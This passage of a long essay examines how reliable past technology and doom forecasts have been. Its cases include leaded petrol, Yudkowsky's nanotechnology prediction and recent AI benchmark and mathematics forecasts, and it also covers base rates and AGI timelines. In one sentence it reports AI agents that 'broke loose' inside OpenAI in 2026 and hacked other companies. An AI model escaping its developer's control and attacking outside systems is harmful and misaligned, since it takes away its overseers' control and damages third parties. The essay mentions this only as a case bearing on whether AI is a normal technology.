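The technology did not arrive. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote this and has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and some readers thought quoting it was as unfair as quoting a high-school essay. Garfinkel still counts it because Yudkowsky now makes the same kind of prediction, that an emerging technology will almost certainly bring doom soon. The failed prediction is a reasonable basis for relying less on Yudkowsky's confidence, but it is much weaker evidence about AI, and Garfinkel thinks the risks from AI deserve extremely serious attention.

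### Dangers that people played down

Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in the Guardian, reply that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl.

In 1924 several workers at American plants that made the lead additive for petrol went mad and died. Thomas Midgley, the chemist who had discovered that the additive made engines run smoothly, washed his hands in it in front of reporters to show that it was safe. The next year the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He was right, and American drivers could buy leaded petrol until the mid-1990s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

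Tobacco followed a similar course. British and American studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and in 1954 American cigarette companies claimed in newspaper advertisements that the link was unproven. Smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century.

Companies that sold lead and tobacco products reassured the public, while the people who warned against them could point to victims. Both cases are therefore a good reason to distrust reassurance from anyone who profits by it, including AI companies. They are less useful for judging a danger that has no victims yet. Neither lead nor tobacco threatened humanity's survival, so these cases are not evidence that forecasts of extinction come true.

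Miller (2026), in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, instead takes thirteen ways in which a superhuman AI might go wrong and finds past cases of each. For the danger that a more capable party seizes control, he cites Pizarro, who overthrew the Inca Empire with a few hundred men. His example of a system that people cannot switch off is the protocol that directs internet traffic, which is insecure but cannot be replaced without cutting off the world's internet access. For goals that drift, he cites Harvard, which Puritans founded to train ministers and which is now a secular university.

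These cases are good answers to someone who calls the feared mechanisms fantasies. But they don't show how often such things happen, because Miller picked cases that ended in harm or in a loss of control. Ethiopia, for instance, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, during the same European scramble for Africa that Miller cites as a precedent. In a comment under the essay, Miller agreed that including successful defences would have made it stronger.

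### Why neither list gives a base rate

A warning can prevent the disaster it describes, and the prediction then looks like a false alarm. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the Year 2000 bug in their software. Italy and Russia did much less and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. But both countries depended less on computers, and they bought much of their software from firms that had already fixed it. The small number of serious failures therefore shows that the predictions of collapse were wrong, but it doesn't show that the repairs were pointless.

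Pollution is a clearer case. Landau-Taylor counts it among the failed apocalypses and says that the normal operation of industry solved it. But he also says that most wealthy countries mandated the necessary improvements during the 1970s, and governments later agreed by treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Because governments acted, the outcome doesn't refute the people who warned of what would happen if nobody did.

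Some forecasters cannot claim that their warnings prevented the disaster. According to PaperBackSwap, a book-trading site, Ehrlich conceded that he had underestimated the green revolution, the spread of higher-yielding crops, but gave part of the credit to falling birth rates, which his book had called for. Falling birth rates may well have helped. But he had written that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anyone did, so his forecast was wrong regardless of what prevented the famine. Warnings did not prevent a nanotechnology disaster either, because the danger had not yet arisen.

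Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction, so Shermer's figure of zero percent was guaranteed. If a thousand planets each faced a 75 percent risk of extinction in some century, about 250 would survive, and a columnist on any of them could truthfully write that all predictions of extinction had failed. If the risk were 1 percent, columnists on about 990 planets could write the same thing. Readers therefore cannot tell from the column whether their own planet faced a high risk or a low one.

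There is a reply to this, which is that survival itself is evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after a large firing squad has shot at him. He would be foolish to say that he could not have observed anything else, and should suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. On this view, someone who thought in 1963 that the risk was equally likely to be 75 percent or 1 percent, and who was alive in 2000, should have moved to about 80 percent for the lower figure:

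0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.25) ≈ 0.80.

Philosophers still disagree about such cases. But even if the reply is right, survival is strong evidence only against very high estimates of the risk. If the choice had been between a 10 percent risk and a 1 percent risk, survival would have raised the same person's confidence in the lower figure from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. Fifty failed predictions of extinction in the same decades still provide only one observation, that humanity survived those decades.

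Finally, the people who compiled the lists chose the cases by how they turned out. Bailey picked predictions that failed, while Yudkowsky and Soares picked dangers that proved real. Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says that a fuller review of Yudkowsky's forecasts would surely be more favorable.

An alternative is to count past disasters, whether or not anyone predicted them. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* recommends this because stories about the future are usually too specific to be probable. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for reference classes for a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI. He knew of no earlier attempt, largely because such AI is unprecedented. The lack of precedent also limits the method, since the rate of past disasters cannot include those that a new technology would make possible.

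### What can still be counted

Disasters short of extinction leave survivors who can see that a prediction came true. If famine had killed 300 million people in the 1970s, more than three billion others could have said that Ehrlich was right. The failure of his prediction therefore counts fully as evidence, and we can apply the same test to the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Could anyone have recorded a success? | Could warnings explain the failure? |
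|---|---|---|
| Baldwin, 1932: the next war will wipe out European civilisation | Yes | No; the war came anyway |
| Bertrand Russell, 1961: his audience will be lucky to live another year | Yes, in countries outside the war | Possibly; both sides drew back over Cuba |
| Bertrand Russell, 1963: 75 percent chance of extinction by 2000 | No | Possibly |
| Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Yes | He had ruled it out |
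| Yardeni: 70 percent chance of a worldwide recession in 2000 | Yes | In part |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: 95 percent chance of nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020 | Yes, unless it had killed everyone first | No |

Baldwin, Ehrlich and Yudkowsky made the worst of the six forecasts, though each started from a real development. Bombers were getting more destructive, the population was growing fast, and physicists had learned to move single atoms. All three erred by being nearly certain of an extreme result within a few decades. Six forecasts picked out by critics and historians are not enough to establish how common that mistake is, but they do suggest that a reader should be more sceptical of a forecaster's confidence and dates than of the underlying danger.

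This scepticism applies most to people who accept a forecast on the forecaster's authority. As The Guardian points out, a serial doom-monger can still be right. Yudkowsky's mistake about nanotechnology is a reason not to take his word about AI, but his argument about AI would be just as good or bad if it came from somebody who had never made that mistake.

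## How well have people forecast AI itself?

People have been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and their record is more directly relevant to today's forecasts than the history of flight or fission. Some of the field's founders promised far faster progress than occurred. Since about 2020, most people who have answered precise questions about AI's abilities have underestimated how capable it would become.

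### Early promises

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took thirty-nine years to come true. The theorem prediction arguably came true in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, though by a stricter standard it might not have come true until 2026. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do" within twenty years.

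The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists several more predictions from the same circle. In 1970 a magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, was more careful, writing in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" was "more probable than not" before the end of the century.

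The catalogue has no category for predictions that came true, so it cannot show how often AI researchers were right. But Simon, Newell and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, and their mistaken predictions are as good a reason to distrust experts who promise a technology as Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is to distrust experts who rule one out.

Driverless cars are a more recent example. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's first paying passengers rode in 2025, in one city, with an employee in the car. The technology was feasible, since other companies' driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers.

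AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of "the loudest public predictions" about AI. Five had come due by September 2026, and four of those had failed, all because they were too bold. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth forecast, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was correct. However, a collection of loud predictions will contain mostly bold ones.

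### Forecasts with numbers

Contests that put the same question to many people avoid this problem. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict how well AI would do on several standard tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best program then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters predicted a top score of 12.7 percent for June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The actual top score was 50.3 percent, achieved by a Google model.

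The forecasters had predicted a score like that, 52 percent, for 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that prediction startlingly bold. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, predicting 57 percent when the result was 68. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether programs could resist images altered to fool them.

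*The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Steinhardt thought so too, but this is an educated guess because nobody had collected the experts' predictions in advance.

Steinhardt did much better the next year. In July 2022 he made his own forecasts for June 2023, and he reported the results in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41 percent chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. Both are close to the middle of his range, so he had corrected his expectations after one bad miss, at least for a year.

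The largest scored record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) answered 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 with known outcomes. The questions ranged from renewable energy to nuclear weapons, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall.

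Both superforecasters and experts have given low probabilities to AI outcomes that later occurred. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Across all the AI outcomes that occurred, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki.

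A low average of this kind does not by itself prove bad calibration, because a forecaster who divides the possible scores on a test into ten equally likely ranges will give 10 percent to whichever one occurs. The comparison between the groups is more informative, since both were predicting the same events. It suggests that knowing the field helped, although it had not helped in the older forecasts that Wise studied. The Olympiad result still badly surprised the experts.

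Nearly everyone erred in the same direction on MATH and the Olympiad, so averaging their forecasts could do little to cancel the errors. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, had given two reasons to expect better forecasts. Long-run progress in many fields is remarkably regular even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and the average of many people's predictions is usually more accurate than the prediction of one person picked at random.

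### The misses of 2025 and 2026

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the Olympiad. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it.

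| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
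| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last forecast comes from a 2025 scenario in which AI begins to automate its own development within about two years. Many readers thought progress in the scenario was unrealistically fast. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario predicted.

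Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that on many tests a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. Someone who sees a score go from 2 to 4 percent and expects each later step to add another two points will make forecasts that are far too low within a few steps.

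The forecasts for software tasks illustrate the first mistake. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey taken between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The record task length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts forecast 3.4 hours by December. That implied a doubling about every seven months, the pace the evaluation group METR had measured between 2019 and early 2025. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

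These six misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If one unexpected change, the faster trend since 2024, caused most of them, they are closer to one large error than to six independent ones. A forecaster in early 2025 also had some reason to expect the old trend to return. Kahn and Wiener should have expected the same when they extrapolated the jet age.

People who knew about the earlier misses kept making the same error. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses forecasts for the year that its well-informed writer published in January. By early March, the forecast about software tasks already looked clearly too conservative. The writer also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, after about six months, the writer thought this forecast had failed too, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.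 The prediction resembles an answer to a question Yudkowsky once asked a conference panel, about the least impressive feat that nobody would manage within two years.

Todd found AI company leaders to be the main group that was too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen would have done pretty well. This fits with the Ledger's four failures out of five better than it first seems, because a forecast with a deadline fails even if the event happens only slightly late. In 2023, for example, the State of AI Report's *Predictions* forecast that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The report marked this wrong a year later, and then it happened. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is a worse failure, since hospitals still employ them long after his deadline of 2021.

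When AGI will arrive remains uncertain. The same 2026 survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

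The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, ignoring the 20 percent chance that it does not. For AGI to be as likely as not overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, which implies a date of roughly 2057. The recent misses are a reason to suspect that such dates are too late, but AI could also pass every test in the table long before it meets a definition this broad.

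### Mathematics in 2026

AI has surprised experts most in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected the Olympiad result so soon. But Olympiad problems have known answers, so success at them would not necessarily carry over to research, and forecasters relied on this difference. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054.

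*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal AI models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026.

The forecasts were less far off than the researchers' median date of 2054 suggests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 6 percent a year (0.94¹⁵ ≈ 0.40). Todd had given 7 percent by December 2027. The researchers' median, spread in the same way, gives between 4 and 5 percent by the end of 2026. If the forecasters thought early years were as likely as late ones, which many probably did not, they all gave roughly a one-in-twenty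 chance to what happened.

One exchange resembles the older stories about flight and fission. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI, called it "pure fantasy". Fifteen months later OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. But people remember Marcus's remark, like Rutherford's, because it failed.

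According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9 percent. It fully solved 63 percent of those 372, or about 6 percent of the total. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim by giving one exception. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer rank at least three of the others with work that wins a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens describes one result as something he had thought was "complete science fiction".

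By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 open problems that mathematicians mention most often in their papers were solved in about six months of 2026, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. No more than four were solved in any one of those earlier years. The count starts from a list of well-known problems rather than a company's announcements, so it is harder to dismiss as a selection of the best results.

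The new proofs also showed how well experts had judged what was mathematically possible. In 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, a computer must decide whether any assignment of its n yes-or-no variables makes a formula true. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the number of steps must grow exponentially with n whatever the method, and researchers had built many other results on it. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

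Experts had erred the other way on matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected that the best possible value was 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes the November proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the best method takes about a billion steps, compared with a hundred million if the exponent were 2.

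Experts had therefore underestimated algorithms for 3-SAT and overestimated algorithms for matrices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the closer parallel to the claims that flight was impossible, since it also ruled something out and the people who knew the problem best relied on it. Many of them, though, treated it as a working assumption, not a certainty.

### Abilities and effects

The most accurate forecasts were about the economy. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on output or employment by now. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had given a general reason to expect this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

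In their account, a technology affects society in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws then change to use them well. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and better AI mainly speeds up the first. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from the delay is widely known.

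Recent figures mostly fit this account. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 16 percent of employees used it daily in the third quarter of that year. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". People were right that AI would affect output slowly, but AI companies' revenue and the share of work done with AI's help both grew faster than forecasters expected.

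People have expected harms from AI that have not occurred and missed others that have. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI had not manipulated elections as many people had expected, while most observers did not foresee that chatbots would encourage delusions in some users. They also discuss Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who in 2021 wrote a year-by-year forecast up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were very accurate, but those about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, as he has conceded. Wise found the same weakness in predictions about society made a century earlier.

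The two also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. *AI forecasting in 2026* suggests that this prediction still held but that AI was catching up. On one leading test, the typical member of the public ranked second in 2024, behind only the superforecasters. By October 2025, AI models had pushed the typical member of the public down to twenty-second, though the best human forecasters were still ahead of the models.

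The slow effects of AI so far do not show that its later effects will be slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer "AI is normal technology" from "impacts arrive gradually", when impacts might be gradual only at first. Someone who expects an explosion of progress once AI can do its own research would also have predicted a fairly ordinary economy in 2026, so the figures on business use are weak evidence for choosing between the two views. Narayanan (2026) partly accepts this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

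The account also fits some activities better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 and hacked other companies don't fit this claim well, unless a company's own tests count as deployment. Hacking can do damage without customers adopting the AI or institutions reforming themselves first.

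In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, even if its proof has already been checked. They also argue that large numbers of unreadable proofs use up the attention this requires. This is in effect a bottleneck like those Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but has no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them. He adds that people might also leave the understanding to AI, in which case human attention would no longer be the bottleneck.

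### Has anything worked as a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that no sign of approaching AGI would produce general agreement, and the events of 2026 are the hardest test of that prediction so far. Many mathematicians now agree that AI has changed their field, but DeMillo and Lipton call the October release "industrial pollution" and part of an old dead end. They say that solving problems was never the valuable part, whereas Yudkowsky had expected sceptics to say that the task was easier than people had thought. The effect is much the same, because someone who accepts DeMillo and Lipton's argument can admit that the proofs are correct without changing their mind about AI.

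People also still disagree about what the measurements mean. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. METR helped run it because people drew such different conclusions from tests of whether AI can do AI research. Some expected success on those tests to transform the economy, and others doubted that the effects would be dramatic. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that people may not know that someone has built AGI even after the fact. They wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their framework, because the framework concerns effects and not abilities. Anyone who accepts that could not treat a test score or theorem as a warning.

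Opinion about AI's impact has shifted slowly and unevenly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The median superforecaster also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, nine years earlier than the median member of the public, who said 2037.

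Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted their view too. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. In November 2026, with Bommasani, they wrote that they take the possibility seriously and plan regular tests to give early warning of it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers AI agents had produced. A clear success on such a test might persuade people who were not convinced by the mathematics.

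The prediction has held so far, but the panel answered in April and May, before the hacks became known and before the autumn's mathematics, so its figures cannot show how experts reacted to either. Its question about AGI is also a fairer test than unanimity, because it asks when more than half of a fixed group of experts and forecasters will agree. If the median date in a later survey fell from 2050 to the early 2030s, most of the panel would expect AGI soon while there was still time to prepare, and Yudkowsky's thesis would look much weaker.

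## How far should past surprises move a forecast about AI?

Past surprises are a good reason to distrust confident denials, but a poor guide to what to believe instead. How far they should move a forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely to have flu as a cold, so the odds are 1 to 1. If 80 percent of people with flu run a high fever and 10 percent of people with colds do, a high fever is eight times as probable with flu. If the patient has a high fever, the doctor multiplies the old odds by eight and gets 8 to 1, or an 89 percent chance of flu. If everyone with either illness ran a high fever, the doctor would multiply by one, and the odds would not change.

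### Four failures, found or drawn

Now suppose that two people disagree about how often experts are wrong when they deny that a technology is possible or near. One says 1 percent of such denials fail, and the other says 50 percent. A third person searches 1,000 denials for failures and comes back with four. If 1 percent fail, there are about ten to find, and the chance that there are at least four is 99 percent. If 50 percent fail, there are about five hundred, and finding four is practically certain. The likelihood ratio is

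1 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.01,

so neither person has any reason to budge. But if the third person had drawn only four denials, at random, and all four had failed, the ratio would be

0.5⁴ ÷ 0.01⁴ = 6,250,000.

Someone who started with odds of a thousand to one in favour of the 1 percent figure would then have to accept odds of more than six thousand to one against it.

Aird points out in a footnote to *Failures in technology forecasting?* that examples people went looking for are weaker evidence than a random sample, and thinks that the stories about flight and fission are much closer to the former. People looking for failed denials found four, which they could probably have done whether experts are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

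Nobody knows how many denials Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell had to choose from, though, and the answer matters a lot:

| Denials searched | Chance of at least four failures if 1% fail | Chance if 50% fail | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.000001% | 6.25% | 6,250,000 |
| 20 | 0.004% | 99.9% | About 23,000 |
| 100 | 1.8% | Almost 100% | 54 |
| 1,000 | 99% | Almost 100% | 1.01 |

If only about a hundred eminent scientists have ever flatly denied a major technology, four failures are good evidence that such denials fail more than 1 percent of the time. But they don't help us choose between 10 percent and 50 percent, because a hundred denials would very probably include at least four failures at either rate.

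The table also treats the four failures as independent. Three of Aird's four cases come from nuclear physics in the same few years, so it may be fairer to count two failures, one for flight and one for fission. Two random failures would give a ratio of 2,500 instead of six million.

Three authors making the same point all used the same few cases, although one rests on Wilbur Wright's memory of a private remark and another on an estimate of 10 percent. Aird thinks they probably borrowed from one another and did not search for better examples, but also sees the overlap as a faint sign that clear failures are rare. If half of all denials failed, better examples should be easy to find.

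Aird concludes that the cases should not change people's minds much unless they started out thinking that experts are almost certainly right. He accepts that many people do start out thinking this, perhaps without noticing.

### Replies to the sampling objection

One commenter replied that even a tiny sample is valuable to someone who knows very little. In the commenter's example, a person with no idea how heavy a gram is could guess almost any weight for a sweet, but would know roughly the right answer after weighing one from the packet.

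The same is true of failure rates. Suppose someone thinks the share of denials that fail is equally likely to be 0.1, 1, 10 or 50 percent, which averages about 15 percent. If one randomly chosen denial turns out to have failed, the average rises to 43 percent. It rises this much only because the denial was chosen at random. If a shop assistant had picked out the heaviest sweet in the packet, weighing it would be less informative. Aird similarly answered that whether the cases are representative matters more here than how many there are.

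A second commenter dealt with the problem better by pointing out that even hand-picked examples are informative if they come from a short list. If there have been only a hundred really important inventions, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2 percent took nearly the whole world by surprise. The commenter thought both might belong in the top twenty, in which case at least 10 percent of the top twenty did. Aird called this a good point because Ord and Yudkowsky care mainly about inventions of that importance.

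The commenter's figure is the share of important inventions that came as a surprise, but someone deciding whether to believe experts who deny that something will be invented needs to know how often such denials are wrong. Suppose experts had denied 10 of the 100 important inventions, along with 990 others that were never invented. Ten percent of the important inventions would have been surprises, but only 1 percent of the denials would have been wrong. A list of inventions cannot be used to calculate the second percentage because it leaves out the machines that nobody managed to build, such as the perpetual motion machine.

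A third reader objected to Aird's handling of individual cases, because almost any old prediction has some flaw, such as being private, insincere or badly worded, that would let a defender of experts say it was not a serious forecast. Aird agreed that this was a fair worry. Selection can bias the record in either direction, so someone who discards every flawed denial that proved wrong should apply the same rule to those that proved right.

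### The coffee argument

In a 2024 essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander examined what he calls the "coffeepocalypse" argument, that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and AI will therefore be fine too. He could not understand why intelligent people found this convincing. Then he remembered that he had once liked an argument with the same structure, based on Russell's story about Rutherford and Szilard, that scientists wrongly called nuclear energy impossible and so may also be wrong to call superintelligent AI impossible.

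Alexander tries to make sense of arguments from past surprises. One possibility is that a past case proves that a kind of error can happen. But that refutes only people who claim to be completely certain, and few do. Someone who expects their lottery ticket to lose has no reason to become less confident of that on hearing that somebody else once won.

The case might instead remind people of a pattern they already know. Coffee may bring to mind other needless panics, such as the one about violent video games, and Rutherford other scientists who were too quick to say "impossible". But everyone also knows examples of the opposite pattern. People worried too little about tobacco, and scientists were right to rule out perpetual motion. A writer who uses a case as a reminder therefore has to show that one pattern is more common than the other. Alexander thinks that nobody has done this and that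 it may be impossible. That is a little too pessimistic, because Wise's study of old American forecasts compared predictions of change with predictions of no change and found no significant difference in accuracy.

Finally, a past case might be one small piece of evidence among many. For example, a writer who argues that Russia will win a war because it has good tanks doesn't expect the tanks alone to prove it. Alexander's answer is close to Aird's. If a war has a hundred aspects and the writer went looking for one that favours Russia, readers learn only that at least one does, which they could have guessed. They learn slightly more if the writer came across the tanks by chance.

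By this test, the stories about coffee and Rutherford are equally weak evidence, but people use them to support claims of different strength. Russell was answering people who treat "impossible" as the end of the discussion, and one famous counterexample is a reasonable reply to them. Those who cite coffee are arguing that AI is safe, or at least probably safe, and one example of a harmless drink is not enough to show that. A reader who concludes from Rutherford's mistake that superintelligent AI is probable or near makes the same error in the opposite direction.

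Alexander adds that even the fear of coffee had some basis. Monarchs worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and people did organise revolutions in them.

### A wider forecast or an earlier one

Learning that experts are unreliable can change a forecast in two quite different ways. It can widen the range of dates, or it can move the whole range earlier. Take an invented forecast for the arrival of transformative AI, made at the end of 2026, and two ways of revising it:

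| Forecast | 2027–2036 | 2037–2046 | 2047–2056 | Later or never | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | End of 2046 |
| Wider | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | End of 2046 |
| Earlier | 20% | 60% | 18% | 2% | End of 2041 |

Widening the forecast and shifting it earlier both raise the chance of arrival by 2036 from 5 to 20 percent, so they are equally good reasons for urgent precautions. But the wider forecast leaves a 50 percent chance that transformative AI arrives after 2046 or never, while the forecast shifted earlier leaves 20 percent. This difference matters to anyone deciding whether to start a project that will take twenty years to produce results.

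Evidence that experts make large errors in no clear direction supports widening the range of dates in a forecast about AI. Shifting that range earlier requires evidence that experts usually predict advances too late. Older studies of technology forecasts found no such tendency, at least among events that did happen. Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious, which is a reason to shift the range earlier, but that evidence comes from AI's own record rather than from past surprises such as flight or fission.

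An expert's claim that something will never happen is a special case, because doubting it can only raise the estimated probability and bring the expected date closer. This may be why the history seems to many readers to show that AI is coming soon, since they start from "never".

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines for transformative AI rather than short or long ones. He uses a demanding definition: the AI must be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and must already be doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median date is 2038, and he puts an 80 percent probability on its arriving in 3 to 100 years. His main reason for such a broad range is that well-informed people disagree today, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that nearly all of those who disagree with them are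 mistaken.

He also points out that a single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches the best human experts is 2028, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10 percent chance that it is more than 25 years away.

In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought it unlikely. He does not think such uncertainty lets people pick whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year cannot carry on as if it won't erupt just because experts also find it credible that it won't.

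### A forecast from almost no information

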